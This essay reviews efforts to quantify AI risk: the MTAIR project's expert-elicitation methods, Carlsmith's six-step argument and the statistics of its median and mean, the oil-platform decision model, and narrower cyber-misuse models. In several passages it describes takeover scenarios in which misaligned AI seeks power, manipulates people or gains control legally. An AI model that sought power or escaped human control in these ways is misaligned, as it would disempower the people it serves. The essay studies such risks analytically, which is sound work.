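The team recognised much of this in 2021. It wrote in the eighth post that if experts agreed on the structure, one could ask them for probabilities, perhaps average these for each node, and run the simulation. It considered this insufficient for AI risk. Its immediate aim was to understand the debates, not to extract a "correct" answer to questions that rested on disputed assumptions. For instance, asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if respondents mean different things by the term or think the concept is invalid.

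Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were therefore working on methods for finding out how experts mentally organised the subject. The main one was pile sorting, which they adapted from sociology and anthropology. An expert receives movable cards labelled with terms from AI and AI safety, and groups them in whatever way seems useful while thinking aloud about the reasons and any doubts. The expert can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in several groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards are together, how the groups are related, and whether other people would agree.

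Each session produces the final arrangement of cards and the interviewer's notes. If one expert puts deception next to agency and another puts it next to flaws in training, the interviewer has found a possible structural disagreement without showing either expert the team's own diagram, which could have influenced their answers.

By the time of the post, the team had tested the exercise only on its own members. It also didn't know how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion, since existing methods of analysis were mostly for clearer questions and simpler sorting. This is a serious gap because the plan was supposed to end in a calculation, and the post doesn't explain how anyone would turn a table of cards into nodes and arrows.

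Choosing the experts was also difficult. Only people who already worry about mesa-optimization are likely to understand a question about it, so the answers will be biased towards concern. Other questions might need cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. The team thought specialists might be better at proposing models and generalist forecasters better at assigning probabilities, and it wanted to combine the two. McCaslin and colleagues later did something similar when they asked superforecasters to rate questions drawn mostly from interviews with experts.

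Asking an expert for a number would sometimes reveal a link missing from the model. For example, an expert might say that hardware progress depends on economic growth, and that growth depends on whether AI short of HLMI speeds up the economy. The team would then restore the link from AI to growth that the hardware module had left out. They planned to use such answers to revise the model's structure as well as its estimates.

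### Doubts about the model itself

The eighth post also introduced "meta-uncertainties", which are things a rational user of the model should take into account but which don't correspond to a specific question in it. The examples were the reliability of long-term forecasting, the reliability of expert elicitation (including the team's own), errors in the model's structure, the choice of the wrong historical comparisons, cognitive biases, and unknown unknowns. The team planned to include these in the model explicitly. Someone who thought long-term forecasting was very unreliable could then place less confidence in all of the model's conclusions.

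Lower confidence in the model is not in itself a reason to think that the risk is lower. Suppose a user gives Nora's 9.2% a weight of 70%. The remaining 30% has to go to some other estimate. If that estimate is 1%, the combined risk is 6.8%, and if it is 50%, the combined risk is 21.5%. The team didn't specify what other estimate a doubtful user should use.

Experts can also be more or less sure of their estimates. Someone who says 60% after years of study gives the model the same number as someone who guesses 60%, though the guesser will probably change it more readily. The team considered several ways to record this difference. With imprecise probabilities, an expert could answer "between 40% and 80%" without favouring any value in between. Second-order probabilities would give the chance that each value in the range is the right one. The team also mentioned causal networks, subjective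 logic and Dempster–Shafer theory, in which an expert can hold back some belief without assigning it to either answer.

The MTAIR project had not settled on an approach but leaned towards distributions over probabilities, because they are simple and suit decision-making. This choice assumes that experts have such distributions in their heads. Climate scientists have faced the same issue. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard elicitation assumes that probabilities can capture what experts know, and that work in decision theory has shown that this need not be true.

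The team was unsure whether the quantitative estimates would be useful. It wrote that the conceptual model might prove more valuable, and that even the planned conceptual interviews might not add much understanding. It hoped to learn whether the work was useful from its own members, outside advisers and the decision-makers it wanted to help, and it planned further elicitation only if the response was positive.

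## What happened when numbers were put in?

The MTAIR team summarized its work in June 2022 in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. The report covers the same ground as the forum posts and also presents an initial software version of the map that "can incorporate probability estimates". This was less than the working quantitative model that Manheim and Englander had planned.

The team appears never to have published the full map with experts' probabilities in it. In 2021 it hoped to share the model files, at least on request, but no public release seems to have followed. One outside modeler believed the project had ended after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had supported AI safety work. Some team members published numbers in August 2023, but for a different and much smaller model.

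MTAIR and the smaller model are easy to confuse. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's 2025 thesis, credits MTAIR with structured probability elicitation and with sensitivity analysis that revealed which questions mattered. But the quantified diagram in the chapter comes from the smaller model, even though the caption dates it to 2021.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Sammy Martin, Chrisman and Englander built the 2023 model around an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The argument is about "APS" systems, meaning AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. A catastrophe requires all of the following:

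1. it becomes possible to build APS systems within the chosen period;
2. people have strong incentives to build them;
3. aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use;
4. some misaligned systems cause enormous damage, on the order of $1 trillion;
5. the damage grows until humanity permanently loses power;
6. this loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe.

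The user gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and the model multiplies the six probabilities. Someone who gave every step 60% would get 4.7%. Carlsmith's estimates came to about 5%.

This calculation leaves out all of the 2021 map's detail on chips, budgets and the seven routes to HLMI. A user with views on those subjects can express them only through the first probability. But the model is small enough to try in a few minutes.

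Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own estimates. The model includes those estimates, so users can run it with numbers from one reviewer or several, or with their own. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown, and the model has no total for them. Any median of the totals therefore leaves out some of the people who disagreed with the argument's structure.

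Users can also weigh Carlsmith's steps against outside views, which judge the question by comparison with similar cases. For example, many past predictions of catastrophe were wrong, which is a reason for doubt, but human intelligence helped people displace other species, which is a reason to worry about creating something more intelligent. Users rate how strongly such comparisons support the conclusion and decide how much weight to give them. If the six steps gave 10% and the outside views gave 2%, a simple weighted average would be 6% with equal weights, or 8% if the steps got three times as much weight.

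### Which median?

The article that accompanied the model gives several totals, which come from different selections and calculations.

| Result | Estimates selected | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Carlsmith's | Multiply six single figures |
| Median of 9.15% | All the reviewers' | Multiply each reviewer's figures separately |
| 10% of experts above 17%, 5% above 27% | The median answer to each question, plus the reviewers' spread | Draw at random from six fitted distributions |
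| Median below 1%, 10% of experts above 15% | The median answer of the selected experts to each question, plus a spread | Draw at random from six fitted distributions |
| Median falling from 5% to about 0.75% | Carlsmith's, with a wider and wider spread | Draw at random from six distributions centred on Carlsmith's figures |

The difference between 17% and 15% may come from a different selection of experts or a different run of the simulation. The difference between 9.15% and less than 1% is much more important. The 9.15% figure comes from keeping each reviewer's six answers together, while the figure below 1% comes from fitting a distribution to the answers to each question and drawing from the six distributions independently. With independent draws, a simulated expert can have one reviewer's view of how soon APS systems will arrive and another's view of how hard they are to align.

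Martin, Chrisman and Englander describe the fitted curve as showing how likely an expert is to hold a given view. But half of the simulated experts put the risk below 1%, while half of the real reviewers with a total put it above 9%. If both figures cover roughly the same reviewers, that description can't be right. The curve does show how much the answers vary, but it doesn't reliably show how many experts hold each view.

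### Why more uncertainty lowers the median

The median also falls because of the way uncertain numbers multiply. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent things to happen, and a forecaster is sure that each has a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.25. Now suppose the forecaster is less sure, and thinks each probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. There are three possible products:

- 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, with a chance of one in four;
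- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, with a chance of one in two;
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, with a chance of one in four.

The median has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09. The mean is still 0.25, because the occasional very high product makes up for the many low ones. In general,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. For independent estimates it is zero, so the mean of the product depends only on the means of the inputs. If the two probabilities in the example were always equal, both 0.1 or both 0.9, the covariance would be 0.16 and the mean would rise to 0.41. The 2023 model treats its six inputs as independent. Its makers thought that they probably aren't, so the model's mean could be wrong for that reason.

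With Carlsmith's estimates, the median fell to about 0.75% as the spread widened, while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell at all only because the model fixes each input's median rather than its mean.

Someone deciding what to do about AI risk needs the mean rather than the median. In the two-step example, a catastrophe would follow in a quarter of such cases, not 9%. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that accounting for this kind of uncertainty lowers the estimated risk from AI. Martin, Chrisman and Englander reproduced the fall in the median but called the apparent gain in safety an illusion.

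The essay had borrowed its method from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. The effect is real in that case because the question is how likely the galaxy is to contain no other detectable civilization. That outcome is at the bottom end of the distribution, where wider uncertainty puts more probability.

The effect on the median reverses if survival requires many things to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if two independent problems are solved, and the chance of solving each is either 0.1 or 0.9. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median risk is 91%, while the mean risk is 75%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks AI risk is like this, partly because so many groups are working on powerful AI and any of them could cause a catastrophe. Others think that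 people have usually got through past dangers without meeting a fixed list of conditions, and that a model that requires such a list will overstate the risk.

Rewriting Carlsmith's six claims as negatives wouldn't settle this, since the overall probability would stay the same. The two sides disagree about which events would have to happen. Martin, Chrisman and Englander thought users should be uncertain about which events are necessary too, and suggested building a second model, in which survival had several requirements, and comparing it with Carlsmith's. The published version contained only Carlsmith's model.

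### Objections to the six steps

One of the model's makers later discussed it at a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other sciences into AI safety. They found the term "advanced capabilities" too vague and wanted to break it down into measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation or spreading propaganda. The order in which an AI gains these skills could change the risk. An AI that understood its situation but couldn't plan well might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. Another might design a biological weapon while understanding little about the world.

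They also found that the later steps merge very different scenarios. The third step can be true even if some developers build aligned systems. To answer the fourth, a user has to average over worlds where aligned AI helps with defence, worlds where early accidents lead to a strong response, and worlds where takeoff is too fast for any response. The $1 trillion threshold fits some of these scenarios badly. For example, an AI that people trusted with more and more power could take over legally without first causing a disaster.

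Another objection was that the model covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI seeks power, though rapid technological and social change might end in disaster without such AI. The 2021 map had at least partly allowed for this, because its Loss of Control output included competition between the owners of obedient AI systems. The modelers lost that scenario when they replaced the map with six steps. The fellows also wanted the outside views to have as much weight as the six steps, which was more than the default setting gave them.

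The forum essayist who had argued that uncertainty lowers the risk, a modeler with experience in health economics, found a different problem. Carlsmith's calculation ignores timing, so it leaves out the possibility that someone solves alignment before a catastrophe happens. The essayist built a version in which the outcome depends on which comes first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war. The essayist took the dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk. Adding timing cut the estimated risk posed by out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

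The survey helps explain why. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment slightly later, in 2060. In about 20% of the responses the solution came first, but a model that uses only the medians ignores them. In the new version, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

The drop of almost a third overstates how much safer humanity was, because in many of the simulated futures another disaster came first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all risk of losing control, which the essayist admitted was probably unrealistic. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable. But changing the model's structure moved the result by almost a third with the same survey answers, and a user who can only move sliders cannot make such a change.

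### Did a model end the oil-platform dispute?

Martin, Chrisman and Englander wanted to use models to make the AI debate less polarized. Their main evidence that this can work came from California, where 27 offshore oil platforms were nearing the end of their lives. The owners' leases required them to remove the platforms completely, but the underwater structures had become rich habitats for fish. The alternative, "rigs to reefs", was to cut off the top and leave the rest as an artificial reef. In their account, the dispute had been stuck for decades until an Analytica model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan, which the legislature passed almost unanimously as AB 2503.

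Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, who built that model, made a more modest claim in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (2015). They reported a "near-consensus" in favour of partial removal and wrote that their results "played a role" in the decision to pass the law. Max Henrion is chief executive of Lumina, so this account also comes from Analytica's vendor.

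Hecht (2010) gives a different account in an environmental report card published by the University of California, Los Angeles. Legislators proposed AB 2503 before the study that included the model came out. Although they amended the bill before passing it, Hecht concluded that the study and the responses to it "could not meaningfully inform the lawmaking process". Supporters of the bill then used the findings to argue for it. Hecht was a critic of the law, but that doesn't affect the order of events. The legislature had also passed a similar bill in 2001, years before the model existed, but the governor vetoed it.

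The votes were lopsided, at 73 to 0 in the Assembly and 31 to 1 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2503*, but interest groups were divided. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2503* (2010) lists the Nature Conservancy and the Ocean Conservancy among the supporters, and Sierra Club California and the Environmental Defense Center as opponents. After the law passed, a coalition of conservation groups strongly opposed a later bill on the subject, according to The Ocean Foundation's *Groups Oppose Bill to Push Ocean Dumping of Offshore Rigs*.

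The agreement also did not lead to any reefs. In *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (2015), Henrion expected work on the first platforms to start within a year. *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation* (Smith and Byrd, 2025) reported that the operators considered the law unworkable, objected to its rules on liability and on sharing the savings, and had shown no serious interest in using it. In 2023 federal regulators named full removal as their preferred option, though they did not rule out reefs.

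The model helped locate the disagreement. It scored each option on eight attributes, including cost, fish and strict compliance with the leases, and users set a weight for each one. Henrion and colleagues found that these weights affected the preferred option far more than uncertainty about the facts did. For the largest platform, compliance was the only attribute whose weight could by itself make full removal the better choice. As that weight rose from 0 to 100, the number of platforms for which full removal came out best went from none to all 27.

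People who thought oil companies should keep their promises could see that this was their crux, but they could not use the model to find out whether they were right. This supports using models to find disagreements, but it is weak evidence that models resolve them. AI risk is also a harder subject, because the California team could at least draw on removal costs and fish surveys.

### Automation and narrower models

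Meyer's chapter estimates that building MTAIR-style models by hand takes 200 to 400 expert hours for each argument, and that new research then makes the result out of date. In the system in Meyer's thesis, a language model first turns a text into a hierarchy of claims and causes, then adds probabilities, so a person can check the structure before any numbers go in. Meyer tested it on Carlsmith's report, among other arguments, but calls the validation preliminary. Checking matters because the six probabilities the chapter lists from Carlsmith multiply to 6.4%, while the chapter gives the total as 5%.

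Other modelers have chosen narrower risks with more data available. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a certain kind of company. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They do this for attackers without AI, then for attackers with it. For instance, ten groups making five attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $3 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $3 million of damage a year. If AI doubled the success rate, the figure would be $6 million. The real models use ranges from experts and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation.

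A companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), links these estimates to AI systems' scores on tests of hacking ability. It compares the damage expected from attackers using the best AI of the time with the damage expected if their AI achieved top scores on the tests. Forecasters can later check such estimates against actual losses, which nobody can do with an estimate of human extinction. The approach's weaknesses include relying on only two hacking tests and treating the inputs as independent. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

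Official demand for such numbers has grown since 2021. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues reported in 2026 no consensus on what the state of the art is.
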